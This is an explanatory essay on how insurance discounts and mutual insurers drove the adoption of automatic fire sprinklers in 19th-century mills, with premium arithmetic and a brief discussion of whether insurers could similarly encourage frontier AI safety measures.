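# Insurance discounts and the spread of fire sprinklers, and whether insurers could do the same for frontier AI safety

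## How can an insurance premium make someone buy a safety measure?

An automatic fire sprinkler is a system of water pipes with valves that open in the heat of a fire. In the 1880s fire insurers cut their prices for mills that installed sprinklers, and insurance men of the time credited the discounts with the spread of sprinklers. Some people who work on artificial intelligence now want insurers to charge AI companies less if they take more care. They expect safety measures to spread this way without anyone having to wait for a law.

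In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. They think insurance can make AI safer, as it did Philadelphia. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops standards and risk models for AI insurance, and Trout consults for it, so all three stand to benefit commercially if they are right. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, uses car insurance as a model and suggests lower premiums for companies that can show they manage risk well.

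Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) also draw the sprinkler comparison in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, but they reach the opposite conclusion. In 2012, American officials hoped that cyber insurance would push companies to improve their security, much as fire insurance gets people to fit sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff say this never happened, and they expect insurance to fail to improve AI safety too.

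Insurers shape safety in some trades. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that fire underwriters created the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. Most American states and cities adopt the association's model codes. The two camps disagree about whether the price of insurance can make frontier AI safer, which depends on some fairly simple arithmetic.

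### What goes into a premium

A premium is the price of insurance, which the policyholder usually pays each year. Setting it is awkward because the seller does not yet know what the product will cost. A soup maker knows the cost of a can before selling it. An insurer finds out what a policy cost only once the claims are in, which can take years. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for trainee actuaries, build the price from four parts:

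Premium = losses + cost of handling claims + other expenses + profit

Since nobody knows the losses in advance, the insurer uses the expected loss, which is the probability of each possible loss multiplied by its size, summed over all possible losses. If an insurer covers thousands of similar and unrelated houses, the average claim will be close to the expected one, so the expected loss is a good guide. OpenActTexts' *Premium Foundations*, an open actuarial textbook, gives an example where it is a poor guide: a single contract that covers all of a large corporation's buildings against fire. One bad year under that contract can cost many times the expected loss. The insurer has to hold capital to cover such a year, and the investors who supply the capital want a return. Part of the profit in the equation is therefore a margin for uncertainty, which tends to be large when a risk is new and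 the insurer has little information about it.

In this made-up example, a mill owner buys £100,000 of fire cover at a rate of 0.5%, or £500 a year. If the insurer expects one serious fire in a hundred years, with average damage of £30,000, its expected loss is £300 a year. The other £200 goes towards its expenses and margin.

Now the owner installs sprinklers, and the insurer believes that they halve the expected loss, to £150. How far the premium can fall depends on what happens to the other £200. OpenActTexts splits expenses into those that rise and fall with the premium, such as sales commissions, and those that do not, such as salaries, and arrives at this formula:

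Premium = (expected loss + fixed expenses) ÷ (1 − *V* − *Q*)

*V* is the share of the premium spent on variable expenses, and *Q* is the share kept as profit. If the mill's £200 all varies with the premium, *V* and *Q* together make 40%, and the new premium is £150 ÷ 0.6, or £250, a discount of 50%. If the £200 is all fixed, the premium falls only to £350, a discount of 30%, and the sprinklers would have to cut the expected loss by five-sixths to justify halving the premium. An insurer that offers a discount is therefore committing itself to an estimate of how well the device works. Ordinarily that estimate would come from loss data, which record past losses and what was exposed to them.

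### When the saving pays for the device

For the owner, installing a safety measure is worthwhile when the combined present value of the premium savings and the uninsured losses avoided exceeds the cost of the measure. Present value means that money due in later years counts for less, because the owner could have invested the same money in the meantime.

Say the sprinklers cost £1,500. At a 50% discount the owner saves £250 a year, and the installation pays for itself in six years. With interest at 5% it takes a little over seven. At a 10% discount the picture is quite different:

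| | 50% discount | 10% discount |
|---|---|---|
| Premium after installation | £250 | £450 |
| Saving per year | £250 | £50 |
| Years to recover £1,500, ignoring interest | 6 | 30 |
| Present value of 20 years' savings at 5% | £3,116 | £623 |

A 10% discount alone never covers the cost of the sprinklers. Even if they lasted forever, saving £50 a year would be worth only £1,000 today at 5% interest. To break even over 20 years, the discount would have to be about 24%.

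A 10% discount is realistic. The Minnesota chapter of the National Fire Sprinkler Association compiled a list of *Insurance Company Discounts for Homes with Fire Sprinkler Systems*. The largest insurers on it offer 10% to 15%, although one insurer on the list gives only 3%. In several cases, the discount also depends on smoke alarms or other devices.

The amount saved matters more than the percentage discount. A stone warehouse insured for the same amount as the mill, at a rate of 0.1%, would pay a premium of £100. A 50% discount would save its owner £50 a year, the same as a 10% discount saves the mill's owner. Policies also usually run for one year, so an owner who counts on six years of savings is relying on five renewals at the lower price, from this insurer or another.

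Sprinklers can also reduce losses that the policy does not cover, such as the orders a burnt mill loses while it stands idle. If a serious fire would cost the owner £14,000 in uninsured trade, halving a one-in-a-hundred annual chance of it is worth £70 a year. Adding the £50 from a 10% discount brings the total to £120 a year, which has a present value of £1,495 over 20 years, £5 less than the sprinklers cost. So a small discount can persuade an owner who was already close to buying. Owners who would have bought anyway also get the discount, which makes it hard to tell from sales figures alone how much it achieved.

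Ben-Shahar and Logue, two law professors, made the general case for this mechanism in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). In the Cato Institute's condensed version, they compare premiums that vary with risk to a tax on risk. The insurer only has to set a price for the reduction in risk. Policyholders who can install the device cheaply will do so and the rest will pay the higher premium, whereas a legal requirement would make everyone install it, whatever the cost. They add that the insurer often knows better than the owner what a device is worth, so owners can learn its value from the discount as well as save money.

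There is decent evidence that owners respond to financial incentives from insurers. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) tracked leaks from underground fuel tanks in the United States over fourteen years. During that time, some tank owners lost a state programme that had paid for clean-ups and had to turn to private insurers, which gave them a financial reason to close or replace tanks likely to leak. The switch cut the frequency of costly leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years in one state. The study compared private insurance with a public guarantee that rewarded care less, so it does not show whether insured owners take more care than owners with no cover at all.

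### Moral hazard, and whose loss it is

Insurance on its own gives people a reason to take less care, since someone else will bear the loss. This is called moral hazard. *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996) traces the term to the nineteenth-century fire insurance trade, where it meant a mixture of bad character and temptation. Insurers responded by turning away people they thought dishonest and by writing contracts that did not tempt the honest ones. Economists later used the term only for the incentive, without the reference to character.

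Without insurance, the mill's owner would gain the full £150 a year from halving the fire damage, plus the £70 in trade, and £220 a year easily justifies sprinklers. With full cover for the building at a flat premium, the owner gains only the £70, which is worth £872 over 20 years, and doesn't buy them. A discount of £150, or 30% of the premium, would restore the incentive the owner had without insurance. A rational and well-informed owner would take more care than that only if the insurer also passed on savings in its own expenses and margin. An owner who had underrated the danger might do so without those extra savings. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), quoted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*, say that insurance and prevention can go together or replace each other, depending on whether insurers monitor prevention and reward it with lower premiums.

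The mill's policy is first-party cover, which pays for damage to the policyholder's own property. Liability cover pays what the policyholder legally owes to others it has harmed. Most of the AI proposals concern liability cover, because the people hurt by a dangerous AI model would mostly be outsiders. This changes the buyer's calculation, which now includes a harm only to the extent that a court would make the company pay for it. Harm that nobody can trace or prove is left out. A company can also reduce its liability either by doing less harm or by making itself harder to sue, for instance by destroying records of its own negligence, as Trout (2025) warns in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* A fire insurer faces no equivalent of the second option.

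Liability insurers have one advantage, at least with products. Ben-Shahar and Logue observe that a health insurer seldom knows which lawnmower its customer owns, while the manufacturer's liability insurer studies how the company designs, inspects and builds the mower. The liability insurer can therefore adjust the premium of the party best able to make the product safer.

### What insurers can do, and why they would bother

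Price is the gentlest of an insurer's three main tools, because the policyholder can ignore a discount and pay more. The second is to make the measure a condition of cover. If an owner accepts the condition and then neglects it, the insurer may refuse the claim. The third is to refuse to insure at all, which puts pressure on a business that cannot operate without cover. *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue, 2015) describes insurers as controlling entry to much commercial activity in this way. Refusal and conditions are both part of underwriting, which means deciding whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price.

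Other terms of the insurance contract also affect the incentive to prevent losses. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) points to deductibles, which leave the first part of any loss with the policyholder, policy limits, which cap what the insurer pays, and exclusions, which remove a kind of loss from coverage altogether. Each leaves the policyholder with more uninsured loss, which makes prevention more valuable to them even when the premium doesn't change.

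An insurer's willingness to promote safety depends partly on who owns it. A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, so preventing a fire saves money for the people who paid for the sprinklers. Trout, who works for the same underwriting company, finds that nearly all the prominent cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals. A stock insurer belongs to outside shareholders, and its motives are more mixed. Preventing losses after it has collected the year's premium raises its profit, and cheaper cover attracts customers. But a rival can then poach the customers it has taught to be safe, and fewer fires reduce demand for fire insurance. Insurers sometimes benefit when one customer's safety measure also protects others. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps the police recover stolen cars and deters thieves from stealing other people's cars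 too. An insurer that covers many of those other cars gains from this protection, although the driver who buys Lojack does not, and discounts of 20% have been common.

### From mills to frontier AI

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety measures can include testing a model before release to find out whether it can help someone build a weapon or will act against instructions. They can also include protecting the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves who could copy and run them. Other measures are safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring for abuse or odd behaviour once customers have the model.

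Unlike sprinklers, most AI safety measures cost money every year, in staff, computing power or delayed releases. The developer's decision therefore depends less on how long a measure takes to pay for itself than on whether each year's premium saving covers that year's cost. The losses are also harder to imagine than fire losses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports growing concern that the risks go well beyond what insurers had in mind when they wrote most companies' policies. It adds that if businesses that buy AI learned they were carrying uninsured risks, they would have a financial reason to prefer models examined by an outside auditor, which would put indirect pressure on developers.

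The arithmetic of the mill suggests four questions to put to the evidence, for sprinklers and for AI alike.

1. Can anyone measure the loss? The insurer needs an estimate of the expected loss with the measure and without it. Schwarcz and Wolff think this the weak point for AI, where loss data are scarce and go out of date quickly.
2. Can the insurer check the measure? A surveyor can see sprinklers and test the water pressure. Cyber insurers mostly send questionnaires, and a company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data while doing it badly. Baker and Swedloff note that insurers may recommend a precaution and give no discount for it, because checking would cost too much.
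3. Is the premium large enough to matter? A generous percentage of a small premium will not pay for an expensive measure, and the developer will also weigh whatever the measure costs it in lost time against competitors.
4. Does the insurer gain from lower losses? It must keep enough of the benefit, for long enough, to repay the work of inspecting and pricing. An insurer that can earn the same profit by charging every customer a rate based on revenue has little reason to look inside any of them.

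## How did premium discounts bring sprinklers into American and British mills?

Nineteenth-century cotton mills burned easily. Machine oil soaked into their wooden floors over decades, lint gathered under the machines, and drive belts ran through holes between storeys. From about 1852, American mill owners tried to protect their mills with perforated pipes, an idea that apparently came from England.

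*Automatic Sprinkler Protection* (Dana, 1919) describes the pipes as running along the ceiling in parallel lines, up to ten feet apart, with small holes drilled along their length. Each floor had its own supply pipe, with a valve that normally stayed shut. Someone who noticed a fire had to find and open the valve for that floor, and water then came out of every hole in that floor's pipes. The better mills kept the valves in a separate valve house, with a lamp always burning so that people could read the labels in a hurry.

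This arrangement soaked a whole floor to put out a fire in one corner of it, which spoiled stock and used up water. Rust and paint could clog the holes, and nobody could test the pipes without drenching the mill. The worst problem was that someone had to open the valves, and in many fires the workers forgot to or reached them too late.

The pipes failed in three fires in Fall River, Massachusetts. At the Border City Mill in 1877, someone opened the right valve, but no water came because another valve further back was shut. The loss was $398,000. At the Flint Mill in 1882, a fire in the engine room spread through the belt holes to every floor. The workers turned on the pipes on the three upper floors, which needed more water than the system could supply, and the mill burned down at a loss of about $569,000. At the Sagamore mill in 1884, the fire reached the tower where the valves were before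 anyone could open them. The pipes did sometimes work, and in 1885 they helped save one of the Plymouth Cordage Company's mills.

### Parmelee's cap and Grinnell's valve

Henry Parmelee owned a piano factory in New Haven, Connecticut. Insurance rates rose steeply after the great fires in Chicago in 1871 and Boston in 1872, and he thought his own was too high. According to Today in Connecticut History's *A Piano Maker's Play to Cut Insurance Rates Nets Him Millions*, he tried to negotiate with his insurer, without success. So he looked for a form of fire protection that would justify a lower rate.

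Parmelee's first idea was a sprinkler that opened when a cord burned through. Dana quotes an officer of a New Haven piping firm, who said that Foskett, a partner in the firm, told Parmelee that a cord would need an actual flame and that a sprinkler should open in response to heat as well. The officer said Foskett then asked Parmelee to wait a few minutes, made a metal cap and fixed it to a sprinkler head with solder that melts at a low temperature.

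People usually date the automatic sprinkler to Parmelee's patent of August 1874. As far as Dana could tell, nobody ever used the design in that patent. The sprinklers Parmelee fitted in his own factory had a valve held shut by a lever and a link that melted. The version he went on to sell, which dates from 1875, was much simpler. It had a brass cap soldered over a nozzle full of holes. At about 160°F the solder gave way and the water pressure pushed the cap off. Only the heads near the fire opened, and they worked whether or not anyone was in the building.

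The simple version was slow because water in the pipe touched the inside of the soldered joint and kept it cool. The pipe and the water in it had to get nearly as hot as the solder's melting point before the cap came loose. Frederick Grinnell ran the company in Providence, Rhode Island, that installed most of Parmelee's sprinklers. In 1882 he introduced his own sprinkler head. A pair of levers held a small valve against the outlet, and the solder sat at the far end of the levers, in the air and away from the water. Grinnell also set the outlet in a thin, flexible brass plate, so that higher water pressure pressed the plate harder against the valve and sealed it more tightly. In most other heads, higher pressure made leaks more likely.

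Parmelee's sprinkler head had sold fairly well by the time Grinnell's replaced it. Dana puts the number sold at about 200,000, mostly to New England mills. Today in Connecticut History gives the figure as 200,000 sprinkler systems, which can't be right, because Parmelee's 1881 catalogue listed only 214 protected plants, 140 of them in New England. A total of 200,000 heads would average a plausible 900 or so per plant.

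### The American factory mutuals

Before Parmelee, another American manufacturer, Zachariah Allen, had also asked his insurer for a lower premium and been refused. Allen had altered his Rhode Island textile mill to reduce the danger of fire. In 1835 he and other careful mill owners founded a mutual insurer that accepted only factories they considered good risks and returned any premiums left over at the end of the term to its members. FM, the insurer that grew out of this mutual, tells the story in *Our history*.

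The idea spread through New England. By 1836 Allen's company was selling cheaper insurance to low-risk factories around Providence, according to Hagley, a museum and library in Delaware. In 1850 a sister company opened in Boston, and others followed. Together they became known as the factory mutuals.

Atkinson (1900), who had been president of the Boston company since 1878, gives its rates in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire*. In 1850 it charged from 40 cents a year per $100 insured for storehouses to $1.50 for certain mills. He had heard that the mutuals set their rates at three-quarters of what the older stock insurers charged. If so, the stock insurers charged between about 53 cents and $2, and the mutuals were a quarter cheaper long before automatic sprinklers were on sale. The mutuals' members could also hope to get some money back.

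Atkinson, an official of the factory mutuals, recalls that before 1878 the companies knew about automatic sprinklers but paid them little or no attention. Their presidents or secretaries inspected each mill about once a year, usually a few weeks before its policy ran out, and not very systematically. Dana gives a more favorable account, crediting the foresight of the mutuals' officials for much of the sprinkler's early development.

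Atkinson names two mill owners, Edward Kilburn and Thomas Borden, who had put in sprinklers without any insurer asking them to. When Atkinson decided around 1880 that all the mills should have them, he relied on these two men's experience, because several of his own colleagues were sceptical and two were flatly opposed. The underwriters feared that a fire among the spinning machines would spread faster than the sprinklers could open.

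Mills were getting larger and taller, their machines were running faster, and owners were bringing in mineral oil and electricity. Atkinson thought the mutual system would collapse unless it found a way to meet these dangers. He told the other companies that sprinklers had to become a condition of insurance, "cost what it might". By his account, the mutuals had made more than half of this change in ten years and completed it in twenty.

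So the factory mutuals mostly used a stronger incentive than a discount. An owner who turned down Atkinson's sprinklers could lose his membership, and with it the lower rate and the returned premiums. The usual account, in which discounts persuade mill owners to buy sprinklers, fits Britain better than it fits these companies.

Mutuals had a reason to require sprinklers. If one member installs them and the savings from lower losses go into the common surplus, all the members share those savings, and the owner who paid for the sprinklers gets back only a small part. A mutual can deal with this by charging protected mills less, or by requiring every member to install sprinklers, so that each pays for his own and benefits from everyone else's. Atkinson describes no fixed discount for sprinklers, but he says members recovered the heavy cost of protection through smaller losses and larger dividends.

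The mutuals introduced the condition in stages. At first they asked for sprinklers only in the rooms where workers handled loose fibre, and not in the weaving rooms or engine rooms. Atkinson's company renewed its policy on one set of mills with this partial protection on condition that the owners extend the sprinklers to the whole site. The owners had signed contracts for the work, but six weeks before it was due to finish, the wooden casing around an engine cylinder caught fire in the unprotected engine room. Work on the pumps had left the steam pump and its pipe exposed, and the mill lost the use of the pump. The mutuals together suffered the largest single loss in their history, although the Boston company had reduced its share of the policy until the work was done.

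They also took over much of the inspecting and testing. From 1878 the Boston company organised quarterly inspections and shared the cost with the other mutuals. Company executives had done the early inspections, but as membership grew they handed the job to full-time engineers, according to the short biography *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*. In 1886 the mutuals set up a laboratory to test sprinklers and other fire equipment.

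In 1878 the Boston company collected $366,000 in premiums on $43 million of insurance, or about 85 cents per $100. Atkinson gives losses rather than rates for the years after sprinklers came in, so his figures don't show how much cheaper insurance became. Losses averaged 16.5 cents per $100 over the company's first fifty years, weighted towards the later years, when it insured far more property. Atkinson expected losses of 10 cents or less in future from fully protected mills. The loss figures exclude expenses, and the 85 cents is before refunds to members, so the gap between them doesn't measure the saving from sprinklers. It does show that members had plenty of room to pay less.

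### The stock insurers wait ten years

Even in 1900, Atkinson put the factory mutuals' share of the fire risks insured in the United States at only about 4%. For sprinklers to spread beyond the mutuals' members, the stock insurers also had to reward customers who installed them.

The stock insurers praised the sprinkler before the mutuals took much interest in it. In 1875 the National Board of Fire Underwriters, which represented the leading stock companies, appointed a committee to look into automatic sprinklers. The committee's report described Parmelee's kind of device as "nearly all that is required" and noted that, unlike a watchman, it could not fall asleep or make mistakes. According to Dana, the stock companies as a group then did nothing for about ten years, although some individual companies took an interest in property protected by sprinklers.

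Dana does not explain the delay. A conversation that Atkinson remembered from about 1850 gives some idea of the attitude he was up against. He had asked the president of a prosperous Boston fire insurer whether the company would insure cotton mills. Certainly, the president told him, it would insure them to burn up at a very low rate, but it would not insure them against fire at any rate. An insurer who expects mills to burn, and prefers to avoid them, isn't likely to spend much time on their plumbing. (The Boston fire of 1872 later ruined that company.)

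In 1886 the New England Insurance Exchange, which set rates for the stock companies in the region, finally appointed a special committee on sprinklers. Its report led the same year to a permanent Factory Improvement Committee, which decided which sprinklers were acceptable, set installation requirements and fixed the rates for factories. These tasks belong together because a rate for sprinklered mills means little until somebody has decided which sprinklers count. Local boards in other parts of the country approved different devices. In 1901 one organisation, Underwriters' Laboratories in Chicago, took over nearly all the testing for the stock companies.

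By the early twentieth century, the stock insurers had become enthusiastic about sprinklers. In Zartman (1909), *Yale Readings in Insurance*, Frederick Moore of the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, a stock insurer, explains the purchase much as a salesman would. The owner asked the insurers what protection his building needed, got a contractor's price for the work, found out what his insurance would cost afterwards, and compared the price with the saving on his premiums. Moore writes that the saving often covered the cost in four or five years. An ordinary property needed $3,000 to $5,000 of work, and a large one perhaps ten times as much.

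He also notes that few properties with less than $40,000 of insurance had sprinklers, because some of the cost was the same for a building of any size. The 126 protected properties he had figures for were insured for about $251,000 on average. Like the owner of the stone warehouse in the previous section, the owners of small properties paid too little in premiums for a discount to save them much.

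### George Parmelee sets fire to things in Bolton

Early in 1881 Henry Parmelee's brother George arrived in Manchester to sell the sprinkler to the cotton mills of Lancashire. Most of what follows comes from Wormald (1923), *The introduction to England of automatic fire sprinkler*. John Wormald was then a young surveyor for a Manchester insurer, and he worked on sprinklers from that summer on. His account is detailed and first-hand, but he wrote it some forty years later and was not impartial. He admired his old employer, and he calls John Taylor, a Bolton man who later manufactured sprinklers, his friend and partner.

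Parmelee began with a demonstration in the wholesale market square in Bolton, a cotton town near Manchester. He put up a wooden shed 20 feet by 30, fitted it with six sprinklers, and covered the floor with shavings, tallow and barrels soaked in paraffin. The head of the local fire brigade lit it in three places, and the heat drove the crowd back. After one minute and twenty seconds a sprinkler opened, two more followed, and the fire was soon out. A week later he repeated the test with broken-up machinery and more wood shavings. The first sprinkler opened after 58 seconds, and the fire was nearly out within three minutes.

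He had realised, Wormald writes, that mill owners would never spend so much money unless he could promise them a reasonable return in lower premiums. So he spent the rest of 1881 and early 1882 trying to convince insurers that sprinklers would reduce their losses.

Parmelee's first ally was Major Hesketh, who had a large cotton-spinning business in Bolton and chaired the Bolton Cotton Trades Mutual Insurance Company. Local spinners had founded the company about ten years earlier to insure their own mills. Parmelee got his first order through Hesketh, for the mills of John Stones & Co. at Astley Bridge, on the edge of Bolton. An order for the Alexandra Mills, in the same town, soon followed.

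Doubters fairly objected that the shed was so small that heat built up under the roof and set off the sprinklers sooner than it would in a real mill. So on 22 March 1882, Parmelee and the Bolton mutual ran a test in the Spa Mill, an old five-storey spinning mill they had hired, with fifty years of oil in its floorboards. They put 32 sprinklers on the fourth floor and about as many on the floor above. They set up two pairs of spinning machines, piled shavings around one pair and lit them. Within two minutes the smoke was so thick that people could hardly breathe. Wormald thought the mill was lost and ran for the stairs with other spectators. The first sprinkler opened after a minute and a half, and the fire was out within three and a half minutes.

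The Bolton mutual was too small and local to spread the sprinklers further, so Parmelee needed an insurer with customers across the country. He found one in Wormald's employer, the Mutual Fire Insurance Corporation of Manchester. The textile manufacturers' associations of Lancashire and Yorkshire had founded it in 1870 in protest at the established fire insurers' prices. Its manager, James North Lane, already gave discounts of 2.5% to 15% to customers who kept hydrants, hoses, hand pumps and similar equipment. He offered a further 20% for Parmelee's sprinklers.

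Lane could offer the discount because his company was outside the cartel. Most of the big British fire insurers were tariff companies, which agreed common rates through the Fire Offices' Committee. Lane's was the only influential insurer that did not belong. According to Wormald, the discount caused a sensation in the trade, and many other insurance managers condemned Lane for rewarding the use of a device that hardly anyone had tried.

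Even with a 20% discount, very few owners bought sprinklers. Wormald calls the effort "slow and weary work" and says that Parmelee protected no more than twenty factories in 1882 and 1883. Some later accounts put the number by 1883 at about ten. Wormald's figure deserves more weight because he was surveying these mills at the time, but it is an upper limit, so the two are consistent.

The sources also differ on which buildings had sprinklers first. Incendia Consulting's *A History Of Sprinkler Development* reports that Parmelee's sprinkler was installed in a rubber works in Edinburgh in 1881, and that Britain's first Grinnell system was installed in John Stones's mill in Bolton in 1882. But according to Wormald, Stones bought Parmelee's heads. The 1882 date is also hard to reconcile with Wormald's account of how Grinnell's sprinklers reached Britain, which starts with a trip to America in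 1883.

### The discount goes from 20% to 80%

William Mather, a member of Parliament and head of the Manchester engineering firm Mather & Platt, went to America in the summer of 1883 for a royal commission on technical education. He met Grinnell in Providence and bought the rights to his sprinkler everywhere outside the American continent. The Parmelee brothers soon sold their business to the Grinnell side, and their sprinkler left the market. British mills could now buy a faster sprinkler from a company whose name they knew.

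Lane's company, meanwhile, was working out what a proper installation looked like. In October 1885 Wormald published a code of rules for sprinklers, which he says he wrote in one Sunday afternoon without looking at his notes. It made three demands of every installation:

- two water supplies, both of which worked automatically
- pipes of the sizes that the insurer had accepted
- sprinklers in every part of the risk that was not fireproof

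A surveyor could check each of these by walking round the building. Wormald believed his were the first such rules anywhere, and he revised them through several editions as he learned from new installations. For years, insurers doubted that sprinklers could protect a corn mill. After tests in 1886 and 1887, he settled on one sprinkler for every 64 square feet of floor in flour mills, compared with one for every 100 square feet in other buildings.

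In 1886 Lane thought that 25% or 30% off would not persuade owners with low premiums to install sprinklers, because the saving was too small. He therefore offered a 50% discount on any property whose rate was 6 shillings or less per £100 insured, or 0.3%. An owner with £10,000 of cover at 6 shillings paid £30 a year before any discount, so 25% off would have saved him £7.50 and 50% off would save him £15.

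The tariff companies at first gave no discounts for sprinklers. Wormald says that some of their managers did not believe in sprinklers and others preferred to wait. A small minority objected on principle to improving the buildings they insured, because they thought an underwriter should take a risk as he finds it and charge enough to make a profit. But the non-tariff insurers were taking big manufacturers away from the tariff companies, so some time after Mather brought Grinnell's sprinkler to Britain, the tariff companies recognised it and began to give discounts of their own.

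The two camps then competed by offering larger discounts, which by 1888 had reached 80% and in some cases more. In September of that year the Fire Offices' Committee issued its first sprinkler rules, which Incendia Consulting describes as the third revision of the rules from Lane's company. Wormald himself came to think that 80% was more than anyone could justify at the time and that 50% was about right.

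The made-up mill from the previous section shows how bold an 80% discount was. Its owner paid £500 a year, of which £300 covered expected losses and £200 covered the insurer's expenses and margin. The discount cuts the premium to £100. If the insurer's £200 shrinks in proportion, £60 is left for losses, so sprinklers must prevent four-fifths of the expected loss. If the £200 doesn't shrink, the insurer loses money even if the mill never has another fire.

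For the owner it was a very good deal. Atkinson puts the cost of sprinklers at about 1% of the value of a protected mill, with up to another 1.5% for the pumps, pipes and hydrants that a mill in his system also needed. Suppose a mill insured for its full value paid 85 cents per $100, the Boston company's average in 1878. This is how long the premium savings would take to repay the owner, ignoring interest:

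| Discount | Years to repay the sprinklers alone | Years to repay sprinklers, pumps, pipes and hydrants |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.9 | 14.7 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 3.7 |

The table combines British discounts with American costs and an American premium, so it is only a rough guide. It still suggests why Lane's first offer might have seemed small to a mill owner, particularly if he also had to buy a pump and lay new pipes, and why an 80% discount would be hard to turn down. It also supports Lane's view of low-rated buildings. At a rate of 0.3%, even a 50% discount would take more than six years to cover the cost of the sprinklers alone, and a 25% discount would take over thirteen.

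The fourth edition of Wormald's rules, from March 1888, included a count of all the sprinkler installations in the United Kingdom that were finished or under way on 1 January 1888. There were 338:

| Type of building | Installations |
|---|---|
| English cotton mills | 233 |
| Scottish cotton and thread mills | 29 |
| Wool mills | 14 |
| Warehouses for cotton waste | 11 |
| Corn mills | 8 |
| Saw mills | 8 |
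| Flax and jute mills | 6 |
| Engineering works | 4 |
| Warehouses | 4 |
| Theatres | 3 |
| Large drapers' shops | 3 |
| Biscuit works, rubber works, sugar refineries, and floor-cloth and linoleum works | 2 of each |
| Paper mills, calico printers and newspaper printing works | 1 of each |
| Miscellaneous | 4 |

That was a big increase on the twenty or fewer four years earlier, but Wormald still called it "not a very creditable showing" seven years after George Parmelee arrived. More than three-quarters of the installations were in cotton and thread mills, the business from which both early mutuals had grown. Lane's 50% offer for low-rated property had been open for a year or two by then, but the list includes only a handful of shops and ordinary warehouses.

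### Whiteley's store

William Whiteley, who owned an enormous shop in Westbourne Grove, London, could hardly get insurance at any price because his premises had burned so often and cost the insurers so much. Early in 1888, just after a fire had gutted one of his blocks, he asked Wormald for advice.

The system that Wormald designed for him had 5,609 sprinkler heads and three water supplies: the public mains, a tank more than twenty feet above the highest sprinkler, and a set of steam pumps that Whiteley guaranteed to keep under steam all year. The supply pipes were 20% to 40% larger than the insurers' rules required. Wormald was worried about tampering, so he had the main valves locked inside a specially built fireproof and burglarproof safe.

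The work finished in July 1888, and Whiteley could then buy all the insurance he wanted. Lane's company took the lead with £50,000. Wormald says this was the first shop outside America to have sprinklers, but his list from that January included three large drapers' shops. Perhaps those were still unfinished. He doesn't say what Whiteley paid for the insurance. The price may not have mattered much to Whiteley, since he had been struggling to find an insurer.

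In Zartman, Moore describes the same thing in America twenty years later. Some properties were so large or so badly built that their owners could not insure them in full. Once a property had sprinklers, insurers would cover it for much larger sums than they otherwise risked on a single building. Moore counts this among the main reasons to install sprinklers, along with keeping the business from burning down.

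## Did insurers drive the uptake, and how much loss data did they have?

The claim that insurance discounts led to the spread of sprinklers comes mainly from two men in the trade. Dana wrote in 1919 that the discount was "undoubtedly the most powerful factor" in the growth of the sprinkler business. Wormald recalled that when the tariff companies began giving discounts for Grinnell's sprinkler, "things commenced to go ahead".

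Dana and Wormald both knew the subject well, but neither was neutral. Dana managed the Underwriters' Bureau of New England, which tested sprinklers for the stock insurers, and his book began as lectures to insurance people in Boston. Wormald had been an insurer's chief surveyor. Neither asked how many mills would have bought sprinklers anyway.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) shares their view. It says the insurance industry "fought to drive down fire risk" through the National Board of Fire Underwriters and Underwriters' Laboratories, and offers the industry's success as a lesson for today.

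### Mill owners moved first

Some American mill owners bought sprinklers before insurers pressed them to. In 1877, a Parmelee sprinkler stopped a fire at the American Linen Mill in Fall River, the first documented case according to Developer Update's *Saving lives and businesses since 1877*. About three years later, Atkinson decided that every mill in the factory mutuals should have sprinklers. Parmelee's 1881 catalogue listed 214 protected plants, when the New England stock insurers did not yet have common rates for sprinklered factories.

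These owners may still have had insurance in mind, as Parmelee did when he set out to cut his premium. The price of insurance could therefore lead an owner to protect his factory even when no insurer had offered a discount.

In Britain, George Parmelee had to persuade insurers to support him, and the first two that did were mutuals founded by mill owners. In the cotton trade, the people who paid for sprinklers often also owned the insurer. The established British insurers followed once they were losing customers.

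Historians of American fire insurance give similar reasons for doubting that ordinary insurers drove the uptake of sprinklers. Rhodes (2015) draws on several of them in *Conflagration in Baltimore*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's magazine. Marc Schneiberg, a sociologist, told him that insurers "really didn't care if they had high average losses", because they could raise their rates to match. Under the premium formula, an insurer that keeps 5% of each premium as profit makes £25 on a £500 policy, but only £12.50 if sprinklers let the premium fall to £250.

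Insurers had other ways to survive big fires. Baranoff's *Shaped by Risk* describes how they spread their policies over more places and cooperated with one another, much of it through local cartels that fixed prices. Critics at the time complained that insurers made cities more dangerous by charging the same rates for safe and unsafe buildings. In 1904, when a fire in Baltimore destroyed more than 1,500 buildings, insurance rates still typically did not reward owners for fire-resistant construction. In 1910, a committee of the New York legislature endorsed rates based on each building's documented features, 35 years after the National Board's own committee had praised Parmelee's device.

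Sprinklered factories were an exception to this pattern. The New England stock insurers set special rates for them from 1886, probably because they were competing with the factory mutuals for factory business. Rhodes reports that growing competition from the mutuals made it harder for the cartels to keep raising prices.

### Why the effect of the discounts is hard to measure

No statistical study seems to have separated the effect of the discounts from that of other changes at the time. Wormald's figures show only that installations increased as discounts grew. When the discount was 20%, George Parmelee fitted sprinklers in no more than twenty factories in two years. By the start of 1888, when discounts were rising toward 80%, Britain had 338 installations finished or under way.

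But between those dates Grinnell's sprinkler replaced Parmelee's, and Mather & Platt began to sell it. Wormald himself says the arrival of such a well-known firm gave sprinklers "considerable impetus". A better product, a stronger seller and a bigger discount all came within a few years, so we can't tell from his totals how much each contributed.

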